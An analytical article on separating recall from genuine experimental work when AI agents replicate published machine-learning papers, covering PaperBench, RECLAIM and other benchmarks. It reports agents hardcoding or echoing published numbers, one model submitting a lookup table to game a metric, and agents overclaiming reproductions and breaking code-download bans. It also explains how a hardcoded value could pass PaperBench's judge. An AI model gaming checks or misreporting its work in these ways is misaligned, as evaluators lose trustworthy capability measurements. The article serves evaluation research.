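# Recall versus genuine rediscovery when AI agents replicate published machine learning research

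## What replication tasks ask, and four ways to reach a published result

Researchers test AI agents by asking them to replicate published machine learning papers. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a code editor and sometimes a web browser. It receives a paper, writes and runs code for the paper's experiments, and submits the results, which a grader compares with the published ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets this task for 20 conference papers and bars agents from using the papers' own code.

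Companies train language models on public text, so the training data for an agent's model may include the paper the agent is replicating, its code repository and blog posts that summarise it. An agent that reports the right number may have run the experiment, or its model may have memorised the result during training.

### Terms

Reproducing a paper means obtaining its results by running the authors' released code, while replicating it means obtaining them with new code written from the paper's text. Replication is hard for people too. In one long-running effort, Raff succeeded on 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

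Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, uses "reproduction" for both and sorts the papers by what their authors released. The best agent in each group succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those that lacked weights, and 15% of those that lacked code, which is the only group that tests replication in the narrow sense.

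Rediscovery means using experiment or derivation to reach a published finding that the evaluators withheld from the agent. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by giving the agent a paper's research question without its experimental design or conclusion.

Recall means using a paper's numbers, code, method details or finding as stored in the model's weights. Whether a model can recall a paper depends on the model's training cutoff, the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

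Contamination used to mean that test items had got into the training data. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) argues that training sets are now so large that this is almost always true to some extent. It defines contamination by its effect, as benchmark performance that is artificially inflated and does not generalise to the task the benchmark represents. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 machine learning competitions, adopts this definition.

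The formal version compares a model $M$'s score on the benchmark $D$ with its score on a similar reference benchmark. One of the two may simply be harder, so a function $H$, fitted on the scores of other models, translates a reference score into the score to expect on $D$. The model is $\delta$-contaminated if

$$S_D(M) - H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big) > \delta.$$

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Based on the other models' results, its expected score on the original benchmark is 37%. Its actual score is 72%, so the estimated contamination is 35 points.

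Comparing scores on a benchmark with scores on a reworded copy exposes memory of the wording, but new items are needed to expose memory of the answers too. Replication tests need new items because rewording a paper doesn't change the results an agent might remember.

Recall of a memorised paper does not contaminate a model's score if the model replicates unfamiliar papers just as well. Contamination is a property of a score over many tasks, so an estimate of it does not show which of an agent's answers came from memory.

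### Four routes and their traces

An agent can arrive at a published result in four ways. It can copy the result from the material the task supplies, since a paper's tables usually contain the numbers the agent has to obtain. It can fetch code or answers online during the run. Its model can recall them from training. Or the agent can run the experiment or, if the result is mathematical, derive it. These four ways leave different traces on the machine.

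| Route | Files | Logs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from supplied material | A value with no program behind it | A command that opens the paper or a results file | Almost none |
| Fetching online | Downloaded code or text, unless the agent retypes it | Web addresses, search queries, download commands | Little for an answer, a full run for fetched code |
| Recall | A value or code with no source on the machine | Often nothing, unless the agent's written reasoning mentions the paper | Little for an answer, a full run for recalled code |
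| Experiment or derivation | Code, saved models and raw outputs, or the steps of a proof | Training progress, errors, the value as the program printed it | In proportion to the experiment |

Agents sometimes copy a result even when they have everything they need for a proper run. Salunkhe and colleagues classify nine of their 400 runs as echoing a number included in the original paper's release, and all nine involved papers with code.

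*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example of the same kind. Agents without internet access had to rebuild biological design tools from training data and either a paper or its abstract. One of the tools generates new protein shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 100% and 101% of the original tool's score in the two conditions by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of the trained model the task required. The structures presumably came from the supplied data. The scoring metric did not distinguish the table from a working tool.

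Compute records can rule out that a reported number came from running the experiment, but they can't confirm it. If an experiment needs ten GPU-hours and the machine's records show ten minutes, the number came from somewhere else. But an agent can run an experiment for hours and then report a remembered value. Using far less compute than the budget allows doesn't prove much either, because agents tend to do that anyway. Those that Salunkhe and colleagues tested used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available to them.

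The finished code rarely shows whether an agent obtained the paper's number or only wrote plausible code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that both can leave the same repository behind. Only the record of execution distinguishes them, and developers seldom publish it. Of the 24 research systems in their survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to repeat a run.

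*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no run produced, from misattributed numbers, which a run produced but the agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. By this definition of fabrication, a recalled number that no run produced is fabricated even if it is accurate. Searching a full log for the reported value catches fabrication but misses misattribution.

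### What a model can recall

Recall is easiest to detect when the agent has recalled a number. For example, one paper in RECLAIM reports an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and rerunning the agent's program shows whether it outputs a value close to that. Models do store data in this much detail. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, it could continue with several more.

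Recalled code is harder to detect because it runs, writes real logs, uses real compute and passes a rerun. If the authors released a repository, the code's similarity to it can reveal the recall.

Papers also leave out details, such as the learning rate schedule or the exact way of averaging a score. Ding and colleagues cite an argument by Crick and others that moving a published method to a new codebase routinely takes local knowledge missing from the manuscript. To fill such gaps, Starace and colleagues gave their agents an addendum with clarifications from the papers' authors. An agent that fills a gap correctly on its own may have recalled the authors' setting or picked the value any practitioner would try first, and the configuration file would be the same in either case. Salunkhe and colleagues concede that a memorised fix would count as a success under their grading.

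Finally, a model can recall the direction of a finding without recalling any of the paper's numbers. For example, *Lost in the Middle*, one of the papers behind Wang and colleagues' tasks, reports that language models answer questions best when the relevant document is at the start or end of a long input, and worst when it is in the middle.

It is hard to tell whether an agent got the direction of an effect from its experiment, partly because a direction contains so little information. It has only two or three possible values, so an informed guess will often be right, whereas an accuracy with two decimals has about 10,000 and is unlikely to be matched exactly by luck. There is also no string to search for, because the agent can state the finding in its own words after running an experiment too small to support it. Chan and colleagues screen for copied code and for labels written from memory,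 but admit that reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

Remembering the direction of a published result also affects a run early, before the agent has anything to report. It can determine which comparison the agent makes, which metric it chooses and when it stops.

### The counterfactual test

The main question in most of these cases is whether the agent would have reported the same result if the experiment had come out differently. If so, the report did not depend on the experiment, regardless of what the logs contain.

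When the experiment has outcome $e$, the agent reports a result $R(e)$. The published result is $r$. Under pure recall, $R(e) = r$ whatever the outcome, while under pure experiment, $R(e) = e$. In an ordinary successful replication, $e$ is close to $r$, so the two functions agree and a match on its own is weak evidence about which route the agent took. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to arrange an experiment whose outcome differs from the published one.

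*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies a form of this test to gene-expression data, using several versions of each dataset. Null versions reorder the cells and genes and rename the donors, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Withdrawal versions delete the gene in question or remove the comparison group, so the data no longer support an answer. Flip versions move a gene's expression to another cell type or swap two genes, which changes the correct answer. The authors recompute the relevant statistic on every version to confirm that the edit worked, so they know the correct response to each.

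The edited files must not contain traces of the edit or of the original evidence. During development, one agent found an old file name in the header of a compressed file and worked out from it that two genes had been swapped. The data files also contained precomputed summaries of the original evidence. The authors now write every version, including the original, with the same program, so that only the evidence differs.

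This is harder to do with replications of machine learning papers, because the agent trains its own models and so generates its own evidence. An evaluator would have to alter a dataset or a software library until the published finding no longer held, then confirm that it didn't, which could take as much work as the original study.

The test also misses some kinds of recall. An agent that recalls the authors' code, or an unstated setting, and then runs the experiment will pass, because its report will follow the outcome. For code and method details, we have to ask instead whether the agent would have chosen this setting if the authors had used another. Answering that directly would take a second model, trained on a version of the literature in which the authors had used a different setting.

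### Recall and experiment in a single run

An invented example shows how the routes mix. A paper introduces a text classifier with two new components, a gating layer and an auxiliary loss. It includes an ablation study, which removes one component at a time to measure what each contributes. Accuracy is 84.1% for the full model, 79.6% without the gating layer, and 83.8% without the auxiliary loss. An evaluator deletes these results from the paper and asks an agent to redo the study.

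The agent writes its own code and trains the full model, which reaches 83.2%. Without the gate, the model reaches 82.9%. The underlying model learned the published finding in training, and in its notes the agent treats the small gap as a bug. It adds a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, which the authors used but the paper never mentions. The full model then reaches 83.9%, and the version without the gate reaches 79.9%. Because time is short, the agent never trains the version without the auxiliary loss, but it still enters 83.8% for that version in the last row.

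The first two rows of this table are measurements, and a rerun will confirm them. The value in the last row was recalled, and anyone who tries to rerun all three rows will find that no program computes it. The warm-up could be recall or ordinary good practice.

The agent's decision to keep looking for a bug makes this case awkward. If the first comparison had shown a four-point drop, the agent would have stopped. If the gate had really done nothing, the agent might have kept changing settings until time ran out or noise produced a gap. Its report on the gate therefore depends only partly on the experiment, and the code and final numbers don't show how much. The agent's notes might show this if it wrote down why it distrusted the first result.

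Debugging toward a known answer is normal when the answer is in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in successful runs, agents checked a rebuilt component against a number from the paper before devoting compute to it. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Agents working on a new question have no such number to check against.

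### Why the route matters

Replication has some direct use, since many published results are hard to reproduce. But people are interested in replication scores mainly for what they think the scores predict. Starace and colleagues propose using theirs to measure model autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tie each company's precautions to what its models can do. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people discuss reproduction as a prerequisite for the original research a self-improving AI system would do. Chan and colleagues write that capable agents could speed up several kinds of work, including safety and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

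These uses concern questions that nobody has answered yet, so there is no number or finding to recall. Recalled code and method details can still help, because a setting that worked in one paper often works in the next, and much of a human researcher's skill consists of such memories. By Dekoninck and colleagues' definition, this kind of memory inflates a score only to the extent that it does not carry over to new tasks, and evaluators usually cannot tell how much carries over. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of memorisation for the oldest and most widely copied tool in their set, but they leave open how much of the agents' success it explains.

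If recall has inflated a model's score, a company using that score to decide whether the model needs stricter safeguards will err toward caution. A team using it to decide whether to give the model alignment research will trust the model too much. Those research questions have no published answers, so the team has no quick way to notice when the model is wrong.

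## Checking that the experiment was run

An evaluator can check whether an agent's code produces the result it reports by rerunning the code on a machine the agent has never used. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses this method. RECLAIM, from September 2026, instead audits the record of the agent's own run and traces each reported number to the command that produced it. Both methods can catch numbers that no program computed, but they are much worse at detecting code the model has memorized, because that code runs the same way as any other code.

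### The PaperBench task

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences, had selected for talks or spotlights. They skipped papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants.

An agent receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, a computer with one A10 GPU and, in OpenAI's own tests, 12 hours. It may browse the web, except for sites on the paper's blacklist. It must produce a code repository with a top-level script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs the experiments and regenerates the results. The committed files may not exceed 1 GB, and the evaluators delete any files the agent did not commit.

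The evaluators then copy the repository to a fresh virtual machine with the same kind of GPU and run the script, which writes result files and plots. Everything the script prints goes into a log.

The instructions to agents illustrate this with a toy paper reporting that "strawberry" contains three r's. The example submission is a short Python program that counts the letters, plus a `reproduce.sh` that installs Python and runs the program. During the rerun, the program writes the count to `output.csv`. The submission earns separate credit for the program, its execution, and the 3 in the file.

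OpenAI stopped scripts after 12 hours, but no script needed that long. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although the agents had been told they could run for up to seven days. Several of the papers train reinforcement learning agents or fine-tune language models, which takes far longer near full scale. A typical submission therefore either crashed early or ran only a small part of the paper's experiments.

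### From requirements to a score

Each paper has its own rubric, which OpenAI's engineers wrote with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. The rubric is a tree whose root is the replication of the whole paper. The main contributions are below the root, and the branches divide until each leaf states one requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. Agents do not see the rubric and have to work out from the paper what matters.

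A language model, the judge, marks each leaf 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Every node $n$ above the leaves then gets the weighted average of its children's scores:

$$S(n) = \frac{\sum_c w_c \, S(c)}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

The weights $w_c$ reflect each child's importance to the paper, regardless of its difficulty. The root's score is the submission's replication score.

Starace and colleagues illustrate the three types of leaves with a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. One of the paper's methods includes a frequency prior, a term for how often each example is forgotten in general, and the paper also tests the method without it.

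- A Code Development leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. In this paper, one such leaf asks for code that generates a model's predictions on a test set and scores them, to build the data for the forecasting experiments.
- An Execution leaf asks whether something ran when the evaluators started `reproduce.sh`. Here the program must have evaluated the method without the prior on all the paper's models, datasets and fine-tuning setups, and recorded the F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy.
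- A Result Match leaf asks whether the outcome agrees with the paper. The recorded scores must show that removing the prior lowers the average F1 in every setup.

The following rubric is invented and much smaller than a real one. It gives the main forecasting method a weight of 2 and the test without the prior a weight of 1.

| Part | Requirement | Weight within the part | Share of the total score |
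|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Code Development | 2 | 1/3 |
| Main method | Execution | 1 | 1/6 |
| Main method | Result Match | 1 | 1/6 |
| Without the prior | Code Development | 2 | 1/6 |
| Without the prior | Execution | 1 | 1/12 |
| Without the prior | Result Match | 1 | 1/12 |

Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly but runs only the main method, and its result differs from the paper's. The main method scores 3/4 and the method without the prior scores 2/4, so the total is $(2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.5)/3$, or 67%. If the agent had run none of the code, it would still have scored 50%.

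OpenAI awards this partial credit on purpose. A rubric with only Result Match leaves would measure replication most directly, but almost every agent would score zero, so gradual progress would not show up in the scores. A rubric with only Code Development leaves would be enough if a judge could tell whether code works by reading it, but Starace and colleagues consider that infeasible in practice.

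Result Match leaves are a small minority in the real rubrics. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to 3,674 leaves for Code Development, 4,076 for Execution and 566 for Result Match. The rubric for the forgetting paper has 872 Code Development leaves and 21 Result Match leaves. Weights can offset this imbalance, so the counts alone don't determine how many points each type is worth.

### Results written into the code

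The judge receives different files for each type of leaf.

| File | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the rerun | no | yes | yes |
| Files the rerun wrote | no | no | yes |

For Result Match leaves, OpenAI's software also checks timestamps and passes a data file to the judge only if the file changed after `reproduce.sh` started. If an agent types 84.1 into a results table and commits it, the judge never receives that table. For this reason, Starace and colleagues say the separate rerun lets them distinguish replicated results from results an agent hard-coded during its attempt.

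That is true of results saved in files, but a number can also be hardcoded in a program. In the strawberry example, a Python program that writes a 3 without counting anything would create the same `output.csv` during the rerun, with a valid timestamp. When the judge grades the Result Match leaf, it is given the new file, the log and `reproduce.sh`, which only shows that a Python program ran. It isn't given the source code, which would show that the 3 was hardcoded.

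The judge sees the source code when it grades the Code Development and Execution leaves, and it may well fail them. But it grades each leaf independently, so the Result Match leaf can still pass. In the invented rubric above, faking the result without the prior would earn 1/12 of the total score.

An agent whose model recalls only the finding, not the published numbers, could still fake the experiment by writing a program that prints made-up F1 scores. The requirement about the frequency prior concerns the direction of an effect, so any set of scores that drops in every setup would satisfy it.

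Such numbers can also get into a program without intent to deceive. Programmers often have a function return a default value when a computation fails. If that value is an invented answer, it looks like ordinary output in a results file. *ReplicationBench* (2025) also reports invented fallback answers in its tests on astrophysics papers.

How often the judge would miss a fake is unknown. OpenAI compared its judge, which runs on o3-mini, with human graders on attempts at five papers, again using F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. But people had made those submissions from scratch or by modifying the authors' code, and nobody had designed them to fool a grader. Starace and colleagues leave tests with adversarial submissions to future work.

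Later benchmarks control the rerun more strictly. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several scientific disciplines, removes all generated outputs before the rerun, disconnects the machine from the network, and records the run time and a fingerprint of the source files independently of the agent's report. PaperBench lets scripts go online to install software, so they could also download a finished result. Disconnecting the machine prevents this. The fingerprint identifies the code that ran, but someone still has to read the program to check that it computed its output.

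Experiments that involve chance also allow a simple mechanical test. The evaluator runs the script twice with different random seeds, the numbers that initialise a program's random choices. If the reported accuracy is identical in both runs, it may be a constant written into the script, because a computed accuracy usually changes in its last digits. This is a small version of the counterfactual test, since it checks whether the reported result depends on the experiment's outcome.

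### Where the points came from

Fake numbers can't have raised the 2025 scores much, because agents got almost no credit for results, real or fake. The table gives average scores in percent for each type of leaf. The o1 agent was prompted to work step by step and could not stop early.

| Replicator | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 hours | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
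| o1, 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three people, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score in OpenAI's main test, 21.0%. At most 2.5 of those percentage points came from Execution and Result Match, however heavily the rubrics weighted them. The rest came from code that looked right to a judge.

People also showed the steep drop from code to results, so the drop alone is not evidence of recall. OpenAI recruited eight current or former machine learning PhD students and had three of them attempt each paper independently. On the three papers in the table, the best attempts reached 41.4% overall after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The participants could use AI assistants, but running all of a paper's experiments on one GPU is slow, and they matched less than a tenth of the results by weight.

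o1 scored higher than the human replicators at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and they overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues conclude that the model writes a lot of code quickly and then fails to improve on it. Its score would follow the same curve whether it remembered parts of the paper's original repository or had never seen the repository and was simply fluent at programming.

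Code Development is also where recalled code would help most. The judge compares the agent's source files with the paper's description, so an agent that wrote out the original implementation from memory would satisfy many of these leaves without running anything. OpenAI thought its 2025 models had probably not learned solutions to such recent papers, but warned that later models might have.

### Code-Dev and the latest scores

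OpenAI estimated that running o1 on one PaperBench paper for 12 hours costs $400 in model fees and that grading the result costs another $66. To reduce the cost, it also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development leaves. Agents don't need a GPU for this version, and grading costs about $10 a paper.

Code-Dev is a poor substitute for the full benchmark. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was $r = 0.48$, so Code-Dev scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores ($r^2 = 0.23$). Starace and colleagues recommend it only as a noisy first indication. It is also worse than the full benchmark for detecting recall, because it removes the only step that requires running an experiment.

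Many of the higher scores published since then are Code-Dev scores. *ReproAgent* (2026) keeps a list of the paper's requirements and links each one to the files that implement it. It reached 73.7% in August 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a rival system, DeepCode, scored 73.5%. OpenAI's 2025 figures are thus long out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. *ReproAgent* compares its 73.7% with 19.8% for OpenAI's basic agent, a gain of 53.9 points. But its figures for the older agent on individual papers, such as 16.6% on a paper about pruning language models, are the ones Starace and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark. That agent lost points whenever its code failed to run or its results failed to match, and the newer system was not graded on either. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.4% on Code Development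 leaves, which reduces the gain to 38 points. Part of that gain comes from a newer underlying model, which may be better at programming and may also have trained on more of the papers' repositories, and Code-Dev scores can't be used to separate these two explanations.

Some teams run the full protocol. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave its agent 24 hours and a newer GPU for each of the 20 papers, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Grading one complete set of submissions cost about $832, which limited how often the team could repeat the evaluation. The paper's scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the time limit, hardware and judge all differ.

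### RECLAIM's audit

To check that an agent ran an experiment, an evaluator can either rerun the code, which means repeating the computation, or keep a detailed record of the first run and inspect it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) assumes that an agent's final message is not enough evidence, and describes a workflow in which the agent may mark a result as matched only after validation checks on a permanent record of its work.

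RECLAIM applies the idea to its 100 papers, which fall into three tiers. Run papers come with code, data and trained weights, Retrain papers lack the weights, and Reimplement papers lack code.

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues choose one result to replicate before any agent starts, and set the metric, the conditions and how close a run has to come to the published value. They pick the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. They tell the agent the published value but leave it to work out the experimental settings from the paper. An agent could therefore fake the result without remembering it, so the audit has to establish where each number came from.

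The auditor is another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, with instructions to treat the agent's report as a set of unverified claims. In the satellite image example from the previous section, where the published accuracy is 79.42%, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Find the command in the logs that printed the accuracy the agent reports.
2. Check that this command tested the right model on the right test set, after training on the right number of examples.
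3. If the logs leave doubts, write a short program that recalculates the accuracy from the predictions the agent's run saved.

The auditor scores each run from 0 to 10 without repeating the experiment. A score of 8 or more means the agent reproduced the result, and 6 or 7 counts as a partial success, for example when the agent ran the right experiment but the value fell outside the tolerance. If the auditor finds a serious breach, such as a number the agent copied from the paper or wrote into the code as a constant, the scoring program sets the total to zero, which happened in 53 of the 400 runs.

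Agents claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 runs, but only 73 runs passed the audit. The weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 reproductions, but only 10 of its runs passed. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, underreported its successes, claiming 19 when 27 of its runs passed.

Three people also graded the runs without knowing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on which runs had succeeded agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. This supports the auditor's reading of the evidence, but the people worked from the same files, which an agent could have altered. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that agents had write access to the folder containing the command log and transcript, and that no check would have detected an edit. A clean rerun avoids this weakness because it produces a log that the agent never touches.

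#### Partial successes and near misses

The agents differed more in how often they achieved at least partial success than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. On the Retrain papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved at least partial success on 22 of 33 (67%) and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9 of 33 (27%). Full reproduction rates on the same papers ranged from 15% to 27% across the four agents.

In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result just outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agents made mistakes or the differences came from random seeds and hardware, because no human replicator has run these experiments on the same computers. Some of the published values may also have been unusually good by chance.

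The numbers reported in these 76 failed runs almost certainly came from the experiments, because an agent that was going to report the published value regardless of its experiment would not have missed it. These runs lower the agents' scores, but they are better evidence of real experimental work than some exact matches.

#### What a memorised fix looks like

RECLAIM's audit does little to catch recalled code and settings. If a package fails to install and the model recalls the authors' workaround, the agent applies it, the experiment runs, and every number can be traced back to that run. The audit then counts the run as a success. Salunkhe and colleagues note that all four models are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the papers' code.

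They expect this to inflate scores mainly on the papers with public code. The risk is lower in the Reimplement tier, because a model can't have memorised a repository that was never released. They also argue that memory alone often isn't enough in the other two tiers, since their cluster rarely matches the original hardware and software. Several builds failed because packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors, and an agent that only repeated a remembered installation would have got stuck.

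All four agents had their lowest success rate, between 6% and 15%, on the Reimplement papers. Remembered code may have helped them in the other tiers, but they could also download the code there. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent ran the authors' main program. The gap between the tiers therefore can't be used to estimate recall.

### Counting exact matches

Another check is to compare the agent's results with the published ones, which requires no rerun or log. Training a model involves chance, so two runs of the same experiment rarely produce exactly the same number. If the agent's results match too often and too exactly, they probably didn't come from new experiments. I know of no benchmark that scores agents this way, so the figures below are only an illustration.

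Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.6$ points, and both the paper and the agent report it to one decimal. If the agent's method is equivalent to the authors', the difference between the two results has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or 0.85 points. The two printed figures agree if both results round to the same tenth of a point. With a rounding step of $h = 0.1$ and normally distributed results, the probability is approximately

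$$P(\text{match}) \approx \frac{h}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.6 \times 1.772} \approx 0.047.$$

Two independent runs therefore print the same figure about 5% of the time.

A single exact match is weak evidence that an agent recalled a result instead of measuring it. In the previous section's hypothetical ablation study, the agent's two measured accuracies differed from the published ones by 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the recalled one matched exactly. If the agent had measured all three, at least one would still have matched about 13% of the time.

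The test becomes much stronger with more results. Among 20 independent results, an evaluator should expect about one exact match by chance. Three or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.2%. An agent with ten matches out of 20 almost certainly copied or recalled some of them.

Small errors in the agent's method make a match more suspicious. If its version is a full point worse on average, the chance of a match halves, to a little over 2%.

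An agent could disguise copied results by changing the last digit of each number, but the same reasoning applies to results that are too close to the published ones. In this example, two genuine runs fall within 0.2 points of each other only about 19% of the time, so 20 independent results would almost never all be that close by chance.

#### When honest runs match

The calculation fails if the experiment involves no randomness. Many papers in RECLAIM's Run tier come with trained weights, and testing fixed weights on a fixed dataset can give the same accuracy every time. In that case, an honest agent should get an exact match.

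Evaluations that look deterministic often don't repeat exactly. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three language models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the scores on individual questions with the official records. Some scores differed, and on one benchmark the scores couldn't be compared because the data order had changed and the software picked different examples. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests how well models build and extend websites, found noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in its graded scores. It warns against expecting exact repeats even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output, but its pass-or-fail verdicts matched in all 15 pairs of runs it compared. Exact matches between numbers can therefore be suspicious, but matching verdicts or directions of effect are normal.

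Fixed seeds cause a similar problem. If the original program always starts from seed 42 and the agent runs that program, the agent's run may be identical to the original. This matters less when the agent writes new code, because a new program usually draws random numbers in a different order and gets different results from the same seed.

Coarse metrics also produce matching results even when the agent did run the experiment. On a test set of 100 questions, accuracy is always a whole-number percentage. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 points, two runs would then agree more than 40% of the time.

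The evaluator also needs to know the standard deviation. If it were 0.1 points instead of 0.6, the chance of a match would rise from 5% to about 28%. Papers often omit the standard deviation, but the evaluator can estimate it by running the agent's code with several seeds. The 20 results should come from separate training runs, because two metrics from the same run tend to match or miss together.

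Finally, an agent can choose among real results. If it trains with ten seeds and reports whichever accuracy is nearest to the published one, the chance of an exact match rises from 5% to more than a third. Every number in the report comes from an experiment, and rerunning the chosen seed would reproduce it, but the agent used the published value to decide which result to report. The log would show the other nine runs if the agent kept their records.

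An evaluator can't tell from a surplus of matches whether the agent copied the numbers from the paper it was given or its model recalled them. To separate the two, the evaluator would have to delete the results from the paper before giving it to the agent. Recalled code produces no surplus, because an agent that writes the authors' program from memory and then runs it gets results that vary as anyone else's would.

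## Rules against using the authors' code or published solutions

Rerunning an agent's code can confirm that it produces the reported result, but not that the agent wrote it, since the agent may have downloaded it from the authors' public repository. Benchmark designers therefore forbid agents from fetching the authors' code or other people's solutions, and they check the logs for violations. These checks can catch downloads but not code that the model recalls from training.

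### PaperBench's blacklist

PaperBench's blacklist for each paper covers the authors' code repository and any other replications online. Agents may use the rest of the web because they need it to install software and download datasets. OpenAI also gives them access keys for Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and for its own API, with $1,000 of credit.

Starace and colleagues ban agents from using the original authors' code because they want to measure whether agents can write and run complex experiments from scratch. They note that CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Siegel and colleagues, already tests how well agents work with existing research code. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives a paper's repository and has to reproduce the results.

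Banning the authors' code gives a larger advantage to a model that remembers it. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but only one has memorised a paper's repository. CORE-Bench gives both models the repository, so remembering the code helps little. PaperBench bans the repository, so only the model that memorised it can draw on the code. PaperBench scores are therefore more sensitive to recalled code than CORE-Bench scores, although recalled results can raise either.

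OpenAI recruited people to try to replicate some of the papers under the same ban. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot but could not consult blacklisted sites. Both assistants run on language models trained on public code, so a participant could have received memorized code from one of them without visiting a blacklisted site.

### Ten disqualified runs

OpenAI enforced the ban after the runs finished. A program searched the logs for blacklisted terms and saved each match with a few lines of context. A person then reviewed the matches and decided whether the agent had used a forbidden source. The review matters because an address in a log doesn't prove that the agent used the site. Many papers print their repository's address, so an agent can put it in the log just by displaying the paper.

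Starace and colleagues found violations in 10 of 646 runs, or 1.5%, and set the scores for those runs to zero. They mark the disqualified runs in their results for individual papers, which cover 539 runs, including all ten with violations.

| Model | Runs | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 6 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| o1 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
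| o3-mini | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120 | 0 | 0% |

The overall violation rate was 1.5%, but it varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule in a tenth of its runs, while the two models with the highest scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had no violations. Six of the ten cases involved two papers on reinforcement learning, and Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 each broke the rule on both. The repositories for those papers may have been easy to find, or the papers may have been hard to replicate without them, but ten cases are too few to tell.

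The disqualifications barely affected the scores. Gemini averaged 3.2%, and if its six disqualified runs had scored as well as its others, the average would have been about 3.6%.

A model with a count of zero may still break the rule occasionally. If a model commits a detectable violation with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in 120 runs is $(1-p)^{120}$. This falls to 5% at $p = 2.5\%$, so rates up to about 2.5% are compatible with the zero counts for o1, o3-mini and Claude. The bound applies only to violations that the search could detect.

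### What a search for listed addresses misses

A blacklist covers only the sources that someone thought to list. GitHub users often copy repositories to their own accounts, and authors sometimes put their code on a personal page or a model-hosting site. Other people may publish replications after the evaluator has compiled the list. The log records downloads from these unlisted sources, but searching it for blacklisted addresses won't find them.

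If the developers of a popular library have added a paper's method to it, the agent can also get the code by installing the library and calling a single function. The log then contains an ordinary installation command. This doesn't clearly break the rule, since competent programmers use libraries for standard components, and a successful method can become one within a year or two.

An agent with an API key can also ask a second language model to write the code. That model may have memorised the repository even if the agent's own model has not.

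| Source of the code | Record in the log | Found by a search for listed addresses? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' repository | Address and download command | Yes |
| Copy at an unlisted address | Address and download command | No |
| Installed package | Ordinary installation command | No |
| Another language model | Request and reply | No |
| Memory of the agent's own model | The code, as the agent writes it | No |

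A person who read the whole log could spot an unlisted copy or a request to another model, but not recalled code, because the log would look the same if the agent had worked the code out for itself.

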